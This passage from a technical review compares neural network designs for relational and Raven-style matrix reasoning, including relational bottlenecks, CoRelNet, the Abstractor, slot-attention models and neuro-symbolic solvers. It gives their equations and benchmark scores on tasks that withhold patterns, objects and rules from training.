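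An earlier paper, *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018), similarly concludes that the designer has to build in the comparisons, because standard networks can represent identity rules but fail to learn them from examples. That conclusion now looks too strong. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) shows that a plain network with no built-in comparison can learn same/different from few examples if training substantially reshapes its internal features. When training barely changes those features, the same kind of network needs exhaustive data and is easily misled by irrelevant visual details. The number of examples a network needs therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on its design, so the Relation Network may not always need 100,000.

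## Testing on relational patterns absent from training

The ESBN learned from very few examples, but Webb and colleagues always tested it on the rules it had trained on. In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) withheld some of the patterns from training, as well as most of the characters. They also built a simpler network, the Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet), to find out which part of the ESBN's design made it transfer. They concluded that, on tasks about relations alone, a network does best if it decides using only a table of similarities between the pictures.

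### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from the part of a system that perceives objects to the part that reasons about them. If the objects are x_1 to x_N, the reasoning part receives

R = { r(x_i, x_j) }, for all pairs with i ≠ j

where r takes two objects and returns a relation between them, such as "same shape". They call a task relational if R contains everything about the objects that helps to predict the answer. On such a task the bottleneck discards nothing useful, and it rules out many solutions that depend on the features of particular objects and would fail on new ones.

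The idea comes from information bottleneck theory, which describes the best summary Z of an input X for predicting an answer Y. The best summary minimises

I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to brevity. Finding the best summary from data is usually very hard. A relational bottleneck avoids this search by restricting the form of the summary in advance.

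The function r then determines what information about each pair is passed on. A Relation Network also passes on a result for each pair, but its function g can include an object's own features. CoRelNet instead uses an inner product, the same dot product that the ESBN uses to search its memory. It reduces two embeddings of 128 numbers each to a single similarity score, which isn't enough to tell whether the objects were squares or circles.

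For a row with the pattern ABA, the inner products form this table:

| | First (A) | Second (B) | Third (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A) | a | b | a |
| Second (B) | b | c | b |
| Third (A) | a | b | a |

The layout is the same for any two distinct objects. If every object had a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with all others, a and c would be 1, b would be 0, and square, circle, square would give the same nine numbers as dog, cat, dog.

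In real embeddings, two shapes that look alike have a higher b than two that do not, so b still carries some information about the objects. Eren and colleagues object that networks of this kind only approximate relations such as equality and progression.

### CoRelNet

CoRelNet processes a problem in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns each picture into an embedding of 128 numbers.
2. Temporal context normalisation rescales each number relative to the other pictures in the problem, as in the ESBN experiments.
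3. The network takes the inner product of every pair of embeddings. A softmax then turns each row of the resulting table into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. A small network with one hidden layer receives the table as a list and produces the answer.

A problem with nine pictures gives a table of 81 numbers. The last network has a separate weight for each place in the table, so it can learn that a match between the first and third pictures matters and one between the second and fifth does not. Every problem must therefore have the same number of pictures.

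Webb, Frankland and colleagues point out that each memory search in the ESBN amounts to computing one row of the same table. CoRelNet computes all the rows at once, so the training signal need not travel back through a long sequence of steps.

The normalisation and the inner product together remove almost everything specific to the objects. Suppose that CoRelNet normalises an ABA row on its own, and ignore the two learned adjustments, γ and β. Wherever the two embeddings differ, A becomes 0.71 and B becomes −1.41, or the signs are the other way round if B had the larger number. The size of the original difference has gone, but the signs still depend on the objects. The inner product then removes the signs as well, because a negative times a negative is positive. Each place where the embeddings differ adds 0.5 to the similarity of A with itself, 2 to that of B with itself, and −1 to that of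 A with B. After the softmax, the table is almost exactly:

| | First (A) | Second (B) | Third (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second (B) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third (A) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These numbers are the same for any two objects whose embeddings differ in more than a few places. For an AAA row, every number would instead be one third.

Kerg and colleagues changed parts of the design to see which ones mattered on the four tasks from the ESBN paper. When they gave the last network the embeddings as well as the table, accuracy on new characters fell, because the network could then fit details of the training characters. An untrained, random encoder worked about as well as a trained one. Accuracy also fell when they transformed the two embeddings differently before comparing them:

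(W_1 z_i) · (W_2 z_j)

Training could have made the learned weight tables W_1 and W_2 equal, which would have made the comparison symmetric, but it did not. Kerg and colleagues conclude that the designer has to build the symmetry in.

### Withholding patterns as well as characters

Four of their tests hold out patterns. RMTS3 is a version of relational match-to-sample with triplets instead of pairs.

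| Test | Task | Training patterns | Test patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMTS3 | Pick which of two triplets has the same pattern as a third | AAA, ABA, BAA | AAB, ABC |
| Same/different 6 | Decide whether two triplets are the same | AAA, ABA, BAA | At least one triplet is AAB |
| Identity rules 4 | Complete a row of four with the pattern of the row above, from six choices | At most two distinct objects | Exactly three distinct objects |
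| Identity rules 4, missing | As above | As above, but without ABAA and ABAB | Exactly three distinct objects |

The test characters were also new. In the hardest version of each test, the networks trained on six of the 100 characters and were tested only on the other 94, except in same/different 6, where they trained on two.

Kerg and colleagues chart the scores without giving exact figures. CoRelNet was nearly perfect on RMTS3 and identity rules 4, and it beat both the ESBN and a Transformer on all of these tests. CoRelNet and the ESBN often did well even with a random encoder. Every network did markedly worse on the "missing" version.

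They had designed that version to cause a drop. Their explanation is that the training set lacked some of the basic elements from which a network could build the other patterns. Listing the patterns makes this more specific. The last picture in a row has to repeat an earlier one, because otherwise the row above would not determine the answer. That leaves ten possible patterns:

| Pattern | Earlier pictures that match the last one | Role |
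|---|---|---|
| AAAA | First, second, third | Training |
| AABA | First, second | Training |
| AABB | Third | Training |
| ABBA | First | Training |
| ABBB | Second, third | Training |
| ABAA | First, third | Training, absent from "missing" |
| ABAB | Second | Training, absent from "missing" |
| ABCA | First | Test |
| ABCB | Second | Test |
| ABCC | Third | Test |

Without ABAA and ABAB, no training row has matching first and third pictures and a different second one. The network can also complete every remaining row by checking only whether the last picture matches the first or the third, a shortcut that fails on ABCB. This shortcut cannot be the whole explanation, because removing ABAB alone also makes it possible, and Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet's accuracy dropped only when both patterns were missing.

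CoRelNet could handle patterns absent from its training, but only if the training patterns were varied enough. Someone who understood the instruction "use the same pattern as the row above" could follow it without first practising ABAA or ABAB.

### Relational games

Kerg and colleagues also used relational games, a set of tasks by Shanahan and colleagues, who designed PrediNet. The objects appear in a 3×3 grid, and the network decides whether a relation holds between them:

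- **Same.** Two objects have the same shape, colour and orientation.
- **Between.** Three objects form a line, and the outer two are the same.
- **Occurs.** The object in the top row also appears among the three in the bottom row.
- **Xoccurs.** The object in the top row matches exactly one of the three in the bottom row.
- **Row matching.** The top and bottom rows have the same pattern, such as AAB.
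- **Left-of.** The darker of two objects is to the left of the lighter one.
- **Colour/shape.** The network says whether two objects share their colour, their shape, both or neither.

The rules are the same in training and test, and only the objects change. The networks train on pentominoes, which are shapes made of five joined squares. One test set has hexominoes, made of six squares, and another has striped figures that look quite different. The scores on hexominoes were:

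| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | PrediNet | Transformer | LSTM | Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 94.7% | 60.9% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Between | 96.6% | 79.5% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 94.9% | 73.6% |
| Occurs | 96.2% | 74.3% | 92.9% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 71.2% |
| Xoccurs | 92.2% | 63.0% | 67.2% | 75.1% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Row matching | 97.7% | 81.1% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
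| Left-of | 99.2% | 49.9% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 51.0% |
| Colour/shape | 47.2% | 31.2% | 74.9% | 89.1% | 80.1% | 77.5% |

Guessing gives 50% on the first six tasks and 25% on colour/shape, which has four possible answers.

CoRelNet's best result is on row matching, where a network has to find the pattern in each row and then compare the two patterns. Only the networks whose answers depend on similarities alone did better than chance. Short training may explain part of the gap, since every network had only 2,500 steps. In *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) trained on the same task for 50 passes through the data. A Transformer reached 62.7% and PrediNet 71.0%, but CoRelNet was still ahead at 94.2%.

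On colour/shape the ranking reverses. CoRelNet scored 47.2%, compared with 89.1% for the Transformer, and even the Relation Network scored 30 points more than CoRelNet. CoRelNet has to distinguish "same colour, different shape" from "same shape, different colour" using a single number for the similarity of two objects. If all four answers were equally common, a network that recognised identical pairs but guessed among the other three answers would score 50%. CoRelNet's score is close to that, and so is the 49.6% of CoRelNet-T, a version that processes the table with a Transformer.

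In Raven-style problems, one rule may govern a shape's colour while its size varies at random, so a single measure of overall similarity is a poor basis for finding the rule.

The 99.2% on left-of is also surprising, because the inner product of two objects is the same in either order and so cannot show which one is darker. But the other seven cells of the grid are blank, so the table also contains each object's similarity to a blank cell, which probably reveals the object's brightness. If so, a feature of a single object passed through the bottleneck as a relation.

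### How much the normalisation contributed

Altabaa and Lafferty ran the relational games without temporal context normalisation because they considered it a confounder. When there are only two pictures, normalisation already reveals whether they are identical, and Altabaa and Lafferty argue that this makes transfer to new objects "trivial".

The next table compares CoRelNet's scores in the two papers:

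| Task | Hexominoes, with | Hexominoes, without | Stripes, with | Stripes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 94.7% | 98.8% | 90.4% | 72.4% |
| Between | 96.6% | 99.5% | 93.1% | 58.2% |
| Occurs | 96.2% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 51.8% |
| Xoccurs | 92.2% | 98.0% | 83.6% | 60.6% |
| Row matching | 97.7% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 58.1% |

Without normalisation, CoRelNet still transferred to hexominoes, which resemble the training shapes, but did little better than chance on most of the tasks with stripes. The papers also used different encoders and amounts of training, so normalisation may not account for the whole difference. But the bottleneck alone did not ensure transfer to objects that looked very different from the training shapes. On the three easiest tasks with stripes, a plain convolutional network with no built-in comparison did much better than CoRelNet without normalisation (97.6% on same,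 97.1% on between and 95.3% on occurs). On row matching, the convolutional network was at chance even with hexominoes.

This does not explain CoRelNet's lead over the other networks, because Kerg and colleagues normalised the embeddings for every network they tested. The Transformer also received normalised embeddings and still scored 50.3% on row matching. One reason may be that the leftover signs differ from one pair of objects to another until an inner product removes them.

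Altabaa and Lafferty did not repeat the tests with unseen patterns. CoRelNet's near-perfect scores on RMTS3 and identity rules 4 may therefore depend heavily on normalisation.

### The Abstractor and ordered relations

Some rules in matrix problems, such as progressions, depend on order. A comparison that gives the same result in both directions cannot distinguish "A is larger than B" from "B is larger than A".

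Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, solve the problem by transforming the two objects differently before comparing them:

r(x, y) = (W_q x) · (W_k y)

For example, suppose that an object of size s has the embedding (s, 1). Let W_q leave it unchanged and let W_k turn it into (1, −s). Comparing an object of size 5 with one of size 3 gives

(5, 1) · (1, −3) = 5 − 3 = 2

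and comparing them the other way round gives −2. The sign shows which is larger, and the pair 15 and 13 gives the same result. Training has to find suitable weights, which the example simply assumes.

Their network, the Abstractor, is a modified Transformer. It keeps the weights of self-attention but uses them to mix symbols instead of the objects' own features. The new description of object i is

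A_i = Σ_j R_ij s_j

R_ij is the relation between objects i and j, and s_j is a learned list of numbers that stands for object j. In the simplest version, s_j depends only on the object's position in the sequence, so the result records how object i relates to "the third object" without recording what the third object looks like. The Abstractor can also compute several relations at once, such as one for colour and one for shape, so it does not have CoRelNet's problem with colour and shape built into its design.

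Altabaa and colleagues tested networks on an arbitrary ordering of 64 random objects, each a list of 32 numbers. This gives 4,096 ordered pairs. The networks trained on half of them and then had to predict the order of pairs absent from training. The Abstractor and a version of CoRelNet with separate transformations learned to do this. The standard CoRelNet completely failed, and PrediNet had limited success.

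This tests transitivity. A network that learns that object 5 comes before object 9, and object 9 before object 20, should also place 5 before 20. The test does not cover new rules or new objects. The ordering was arbitrary, so no network could have inferred where a 65th object belonged.

Another experiment by Altabaa and colleagues comes a little closer to changing the rule. The networks sorted lists of ten objects by one attribute, using a second to break ties. They were first trained with the values of the main attribute in one order, then trained on a different order. The earlier training helped the Abstractor learn the new order much faster but did not help an ordinary Transformer. The Abstractor still had to train on the new order, whereas PGM's transfer tests allow no further training.

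Whether symmetry helped depended on the task. Separate transformations were necessary for learning an order, but they harmed transfer in same/different tasks. Altabaa and Lafferty found the same harm in a task based on the card game Set, in which a network must detect whether any three of five cards form a "set". Three cards form a set if each of their four attributes is either the same on all three or different on all three. Their network computes 16 similarities for each pair of cards and detects patterns in these similarities within groups of three cards. It recognised sets absent from training with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for CoRelNet and 50% for guessing. When the network could apply different transformations to the two cards in a pair, it fitted the training data but did not generalise.

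When the network used only one similarity per pair, one of ten runs reached 98.5%, while the others stayed below 65%. A single similarity can therefore be enough for a rule about several attributes, but training rarely finds that solution.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, give another example of a built-in comparison that suits one task but not another. They added a relational bottleneck to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. On a match-to-sample task, this network needed less computation than the plain MLP or a Transformer. It did not learn well on a second task, finding the one point that is not on the same line as the others, until Tong and Pehlevan added more layers after the comparison. The plain MLP generalised about as well as this deeper version.

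A network with a bottleneck therefore still relies on assumptions about the rule. A designer who chooses a symmetric comparison assumes that the important relations will be about sameness, while one who chooses separate transformations gives up some transfer on sameness so that the network can handle order. Either choice is reasonable when the designer knows which kind of rule will come up, but a test of unseen rules is meant to withhold that information.

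The benefit also shrinks when the answer depends on more than relations. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a successor to the Abstractor achieves large gains in data efficiency on purely relational tasks. On ordinary web text, the paper reports only a small improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 16.94 to 16.09.

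### Irrelevant background colours

In the four basic tasks, every detail of a picture matters because the answer depends only on whether pictures are identical. Kerg and colleagues made the tasks harder by giving each character a coloured background that was irrelevant to the answer. Two pictures of the same character now counted as the same even if their backgrounds differed.

A random encoder did poorly, though it had been good enough before. Trained encoders also struggled to ignore the colour, and often did well only with a strong L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values in the embeddings and so pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

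This is hard because the inner product does not show which parts of two embeddings match. Suppose that one part of the embedding represents the shape and another the colour, and that each matching part adds 1 to the similarity. A red square then has a similarity of 1 both to a blue square, because their shapes match, and to a red circle, because their colours match. The next network receives only the table, not the embeddings, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. The encoder therefore has to discard the colour before the comparison, even for shapes absent from training.

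Kerg and colleagues then showed the shapes and colours in separate pictures, in the order shape, colour, shape, colour. CoRelNet stayed close to perfect on same/different even when it trained on only two shapes, while the ESBN and the Transformer got worse as the number of training shapes fell. In this setup, CoRelNet only has to learn to use the similarity between the first and third pictures and ignore the rest of the table. It could therefore ignore distractions that appeared at known positions in the sequence, but could not reliably ignore those in the same picture as the relevant shape.

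PGM is closer to the harder version, because each shape has a size, colour and type, and the relevant attribute changes from problem to problem. An encoder that always discarded colour would fail whenever the rule depended on colour. Kerg and colleagues leave problems with several rules and distractions to future work.

An irrelevant feature can also lead a solver to a specific wrong answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests models that take both images and text on match-to-sample problems, in which one choice has the same relation as the examples and the other matches their objects. A solver that goes by appearance would therefore pick the wrong choice, not just become less certain.

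### Whether a new arrangement is a new kind of rule

Kerg and colleagues describe their tests as generalisation to "unseen relations". Whether that description fits depends on what counts as a relation. Three pictures can form five patterns of same and different, and RMTS3 uses all of them:

| Pattern | First = second | First = third | Second = third | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | yes | yes | yes | Training |
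| ABA | no | yes | no | Training |
| BAA | no | no | yes | Training |
| AAB | yes | no | no | Test |
| ABC | no | no | no | Test |

AAB and ABC are new as whole patterns, but each of the three comparisons came out both "yes" and "no" in training, so the test patterns are new combinations of familiar results. The instruction is still to pick the triplet whose pattern matches. A solver that checks the three comparisons one by one can handle all five patterns in the same way.

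This test is closest to a new combination of known parts on the scale of novelty from the first section, and its objects are new as well. It is harder than the tests in the ESBN paper, where only the objects were new. A network that had memorised AAA, ABA and BAA as three separate templates would fail it, so CoRelNet's near-perfect score is good evidence that it had learned something more general than the training patterns. The score is weaker evidence about new kinds of rule, because the designers had supplied the comparison that all five patterns are built from.

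Kerg and colleagues use the word "relation" even more loosely in another test, which extends distribution-of-three to rows of ten characters and counts each way of reordering the first row as a relation. They trained only on reorderings that keep the first seven characters in the first seven places, in any order, which make up one in 120 of all possible reorderings, and tested on the rest. Although the test reorderings are new, the rule is still that both rows contain the same characters.

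None of these experiments withholds a relation type the way PGM does. An equivalent test would train a network only on patterns of same and different, then test it on a progression. A solver that represents only which panels match could not pass, because small-medium-large and small-large-medium both consist of three different panels (ABC). Graded similarities would distinguish these two sequences, since a medium shape is more like a small one than a large one is. But if the comparison is symmetric, small-medium-large would still have the same similarities between panels as large-medium-small.

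## Models that separate objects from rules

The ESBN and CoRelNet worked well on pictures that each showed one object. A PGM panel can contain up to 16 shapes and lines, and a network can't compare objects it hasn't separated. Several newer systems therefore split a picture into objects first, then look for the rule. Some learn their rules from examples, while others use rules that their designers wrote.

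### One embedding for several objects

Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, use a panel showing a red square and a blue triangle to explain the binding problem. Suppose a network has one pattern of numbers for each of red, blue, square and triangle, and represents the panel by adding up all four. A panel showing a blue square and a red triangle would give the same total, so the network could not tell which colour belonged to which shape. An embedding like WReN's need not be a plain sum, but the network has to learn from examples how to keep the objects separate.

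In *Learning to reason over visual objects*, Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023) measured how much it helps to represent objects separately. Their Slot Transformer Scoring Network (STSN) does this and passes all the object representations to a Transformer. A version trained without dropout scored 93.4% on I-RAVEN, but only 71.0% when it had a single embedding per panel. Accuracy fell by 8 points for panels with one central figure, 25 points for a 3×3 grid of figures, and 37 points for a small grid inside a larger figure.

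STSN's best run, with dropout, reached 95.7%. This result may be hard to reproduce. *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (2023) reports only 52.6% for STSN on I-RAVEN and suggests that different training settings may explain the difference.

### Slot attention

STSN finds the objects with slot attention, a method from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is an embedding intended for one object, and the designer chooses the number of slots in advance. The method works as follows:

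1. A convolutional network computes a list of features for each location in the picture.
2. The slots start with random values.
3. The method compares every location with every slot, using a dot product.
4. A softmax turns each location's results into weights that add up to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot updates itself using a weighted average of the features.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, three times in the models described here.

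If a_nk is the match between location n and slot k, the weight is

w_nk = exp(a_nk) / Σ_j exp(a_nj)

The slots therefore compete for each location. If a location's matches with two slots are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first slot takes most of that location's features.

STSN learns to assign the objects in a picture to separate slots without needing labels for them. A second network redraws the picture from the slots, with each slot producing its own part, and training reduces the difference between the redrawn picture and the original. Mondal and colleagues found that the slots matched the objects in PGM panels almost perfectly and that the spare slots stayed empty.

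### How SLOT-DWN scores an answer

Eren and colleagues combined slot attention with a network made of look-up tables, which they call SLOT-DWN. It learns from right answers alone, without labels for the rules. In a distribution-of-three problem, it receives the whole grid as one picture, with one of the answer choices filling the gap, and proceeds as follows:

1. **Slots.** Slot attention extracts six objects, each a list of 64 numbers. This part has already trained on redrawing pictures and doesn't change further.
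2. **Filtering.** SLOT-DWN discards any slot that attended to almost nothing. A same/different problem leaves two slots out of six.
3. **Sorting.** It finds the centre of the area that each slot attended to, and orders the slots from top to bottom and left to right. Slot attention returns them in random order, but the look-up tables need each place in the list to mean the same thing every time.
4. **Conversion to bits.** It normalises each number across the objects in the problem and compares it with five thresholds. A number that exceeds only the first three becomes 11100. Each object becomes 320 bits, and similar numbers differ in few bits.
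5. **Comparison.** For each pair of objects, 320 small tables compare the bits in matching places. The same tables serve every pair. Six objects make 15 pairs, which gives 4,800 bits.
6. **Combination.** Each of 1,024 further tables reads four of those bits and returns one. Training determines both the contents of the tables and which bits they read.
7. **Count.** The score is the number of 1s, divided by a constant. SLOT-DWN repeats the process for the other choices and picks the highest score.

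A comparison table has one entry for each possible pair of bits. These are three of the 16 tables that training could produce:

| First object's bit | Second object's bit | "Equal" | "First is larger" | "Copy the first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second table returns 1 when the first object's number exceeds a threshold and the second object's does not. SLOT-DWN can therefore represent order, which a symmetric comparison can't, as well as sameness. But the third table passes on a feature of one object without comparing the two. Eren and colleagues write that the layer encodes how two objects differ rather than what they are, but the design encourages this without enforcing it.

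When the model learned which bits to compare, instead of using a fixed pairing of matching bits, accuracy on distribution-of-three fell from 84.4% to 67.1%. Without sorting, it fell to 56.3%.

### Unseen characters

The first group of tests uses a harder version of the ESBN paper's four tasks, from *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023). All the characters in a problem appear in one picture, each shifted by up to five pixels. As in the ESBN experiments, in the main test the networks train on between 40 and 8,640 problems made from five characters, then are tested on problems made from the other 95.

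The comparison also includes GAMR, OCRA and Slot-Abstractor. GAMR moves its attention around the picture and stores what it finds. OCRA, from the same paper by Webb and colleagues, takes the dot product of every pair of slots, adds the positions of the two objects, and passes the results to a Transformer. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) introduced Slot-Abstractor, which feeds the slots into layers based on the Abstractor.

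| Model | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRelNet with slots | 50.5% | 49.8% | 26.8% | 43.5% |
| Relation Network with slots | 77.3% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.0% |
| Transformer with slots | 68.5% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| GAMR | 83.5% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| OCRA | 88.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% |
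| Slot-Abstractor | 96.4% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

In Eren and colleagues' comparison, SLOT-DWN did best on same/different and about as well as OCRA on the last two tasks. They left out Slot-Abstractor, although they included it in their other two groups of tests. Slot-Abstractor beat SLOT-DWN on three of the four tasks, including by 11 points on distribution-of-three.

SLOT-DWN's advantage over OCRA grew when training used even fewer characters. With two characters, it scored 85.3% on same/different, compared with 66.5% for OCRA. With four, it scored 72.1% on distribution-of-three, compared with 65.6%. When the training problems also left out reorderings of the characters in the grid, SLOT-DWN still scored 57.9%, while OCRA fell to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

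CoRelNet was at or near chance on three tasks, despite its relational bottleneck. The ESBN did no better with slots. Webb and colleagues attribute this to the random order of the slots, which prevents both networks from matching a similarity to the objects it refers to. OCRA and Slot-Abstractor avoid this by keeping each object's position separate from its other features.

The Relation Network's results also lower the estimate of how many examples a pairwise network needs. Given slots and one answer choice at a time, it scored 97.8% on distribution-of-three after training on 10,000 problems with all 100 characters, compared with 35.6% in the ESBN paper. Either change could explain the improvement, but comparing pairs was evidently not the main obstacle. The network still transferred poorly after training on only five characters.

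Eren and colleagues also checked whether SLOT-DWN had learned the rule by marking a random choice as correct in each distribution-of-three problem. Accuracy fell to 23.8%. This is weak evidence that it had learned the rule, because no solver can beat guessing when the correct answers are random.

### The odd orientation

The second group of tests measures learning from few examples. Each problem shows three panels containing squares, ellipses, triangles or hearts. In the easy version, each panel has one object, and the solver has to find the rotated one. In the hard version, each panel has two objects, and only one of them is rotated in the odd panel. Size, position and shape can vary as distractions. The models trained on 1,000 or 100 problems and were tested on 1,000 others, where guessing would score 33.3%.

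| Model | Easy, 1,000 | Easy, 100 | Hard, 1,000 | Hard, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 97.6% | 79.2% | 89.0% | 82.3% |
| OCRA | 90.7% | 56.5% | 93.7% | 43.5% |
| Slot-Abstractor | 92.5% | 34.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| SLOT-DWN | 97.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 77.5% |

With 100 problems, SLOT-DWN did far better than the two Transformer-based models, and Slot-Abstractor learned almost nothing. But Eren and colleagues searched for good settings for SLOT-DWN and reused existing settings for the other models, so tuning those models carefully might narrow the gap. With 1,000 hard problems, the differences between SLOT-DWN, OCRA and Slot-Abstractor are too small to matter, given that each score averages only three runs.

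### Matrices with several relations

The third group comes closest to Raven's test. Each panel of a 3×3 grid holds one object with a shape, size, grey level and rotation. A problem has one, two or three relations, which run along rows, columns or diagonals. For each number of relations, the models trained on 5,000 problems with simple geometric shapes. The test set had 500 problems with the same shapes and 500 with new ones, such as stars and card suits. The sizes, grey levels and rotations in both halves had appeared in training.

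| Model | One relation, familiar / new shapes | Two relations, familiar / new | Three relations, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIQ | 73.3% / 70.2% | 74.1% / 71.9% | 76.0% / 73.2% |
| GAMR | 83.7% / 79.0% | 76.3% / 65.7% | 74.8% / 66.1% |
| OCRA | 98.3% / 87.5% | 88.5% / 79.1% | 84.8% / 76.9% |
| Slot-Abstractor | 99.5% / 92.3% | 92.1% / 80.0% | 88.3% / 78.3% |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% / 83.8% | 84.7% / 75.9% | 80.3% / 70.4% |

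DeepIQ, an older system with a separate small network for each feature, beat SLOT-DWN by almost 3 points on problems with three relations and new shapes, although Eren and colleagues write that SLOT-DWN outperforms it. SLOT-DWN also scored below OCRA and Slot-Abstractor throughout. It lost 9 to 11 points on new shapes, about as much as they did. Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only matching bits makes it hard to combine rules about different attributes.

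Some of the loss on new shapes probably comes from perception, because slot attention had trained only on the geometric shapes. To find out what each stage represented, Eren and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the bits inside SLOT-DWN, using problems with one relation. A classifier trained on the object bits detected rules about size or grey equally well with familiar and new shapes, but its accuracy on rotation rules fell from 64.8% with familiar shapes to 40.1% with new ones.

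The classifiers identified the direction of the rule more accurately from later layers of the network. With familiar shapes, their accuracy was 67.5% from the object bits, 80.7% after the comparison tables and 86.4% after the next layer. Random comparison tables gave 75.9%, so much of the first gain came from the wiring the designers chose rather than from what the tables learned.

SLOT-DWN is also smaller than Slot-Abstractor, with 1.66 million trainable parameters instead of 2.78 million. Its reasoning stage needs about 400 times less computation, but both models use most of their computation to find the slots, so the total computation falls by only about 2%, by Eren and colleagues' own figures.

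### Object-based models on PGM

Eren and colleagues did not test SLOT-DWN on PGM, but their point that near-perfect models fall close to chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes mostly holds for two other object-based models, each with a single trained network per split:

| Split | WReN | STSN | Slot-Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
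| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | – | 63.3% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | – | 78.3% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | – | 20.4% |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4% | – | 16.7% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5% | – | 14.3% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 20.4% | 39.3% |

Eren and colleagues also note that accuracy drops sharply as the training set shrinks. When the training set was cut to a fifth of its size, which still left 240,000 problems, STSN's neutral score fell from 98.2% to 53.4% and Slot-Abstractor's from 91.5% to 71.3%.

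Slot-Abstractor was much better than WReN at recombining familiar triples, but hardly better when a triple or an attribute was new. Other networks did somewhat better on some of these splits, but none of those Mondal and colleagues list exceeded 33% accuracy on held-out triples or either held-out attribute.

Slot-Abstractor scored 39.3% on extrapolation, well above chance, but its slot attention had been trained on images from the neutral split, which contain every grey and size. The greys and sizes in the extrapolation test were therefore new only to the part of the model that infers rules. STSN's slot attention was also trained on the full range, but STSN scored only 20.4%. So difficulty perceiving unfamiliar greys, which Barrett and colleagues had suggested as a cause, can't fully explain failures on extrapolation.

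Slot attention has to record shape colour to redraw the panels, but Slot-Abstractor still scored only 14.3% when that attribute was held out.

A high score on PGM doesn't guarantee success on another dataset. Jahrens and Martinetz's network scored 98.0% on PGM, but only 29.8% when Mondal and colleagues trained it on I-RAVEN. Mondal's team suspects that its design is too specific to PGM, although I-RAVEN's much smaller training set may also have lowered its score.

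### Rules supplied in advance

PrAE, NVSA and ALANS combine a neural network for perception with a symbolic component for the rules. According to Eren and colleagues, PrAE applies logic to the probabilities of each attribute value and is trained on labels for the rules. NVSA, by Hersche and colleagues, replaces the logic with faster operations on long vectors. Eren and colleagues object that the designers of such systems usually specify the attributes and rules instead of having the system discover them.

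For RAVEN, NVSA has a list of four kinds of rule: constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution-of-three. To check for addition, it represents a number v as a vector e raised to the power v. Its combining operation, ⊙, then adds the exponents:

e² ⊙ e³ = e⁵

NVSA tests each rule on the two complete rows. For example, if the first two panels of a row have two and three objects, applying the correct rule to their vectors should give a vector that matches the third panel's. NVSA then applies the best-fitting rule to the last row and picks the answer choice closest to its prediction. It predicts without using the choices, so it can't find the answer by majority vote among them. It scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN.

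Training adjusts only the network that perceives the panels, and the rules stay as the designers wrote them. Hersche and colleagues also withheld some rule-attribute pairs from training, such as the constant rule applied to shape type, and NVSA did much better on these pairs than two neural networks did. But the program already contained the constant rule and could apply it to shape type, so NVSA only had to learn to recognise the shapes.

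Tests of a solver of this kind can show that it perceives the panels accurately and chooses the right rule from its list, but not that it could acquire a new rule, because learning never adds one to the list. If a row followed XOR, a version with only these four rules would choose the closest fit among them, and a programmer would have to add XOR.

ALANS, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*, goes further by working out the operation afresh for each problem. It represents the value k of an attribute as a matrix, M^k M_0, so that multiplying by M moves one step up the scale. For a rule in which two panels determine the third, it looks for the matrix T that minimises

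Σ_i ‖A_i T B_i − C_i‖² + λ‖T‖²

Here A_i, B_i and C_i are the matrices for the three panels in complete row i, and the last term keeps T small. ALANS then uses T to predict the missing panel. If the rule is addition and M_0 has an inverse, T can be M_0⁻¹, because M^a M_0 × M_0⁻¹ × M^b M_0 = M^(a+b) M_0.

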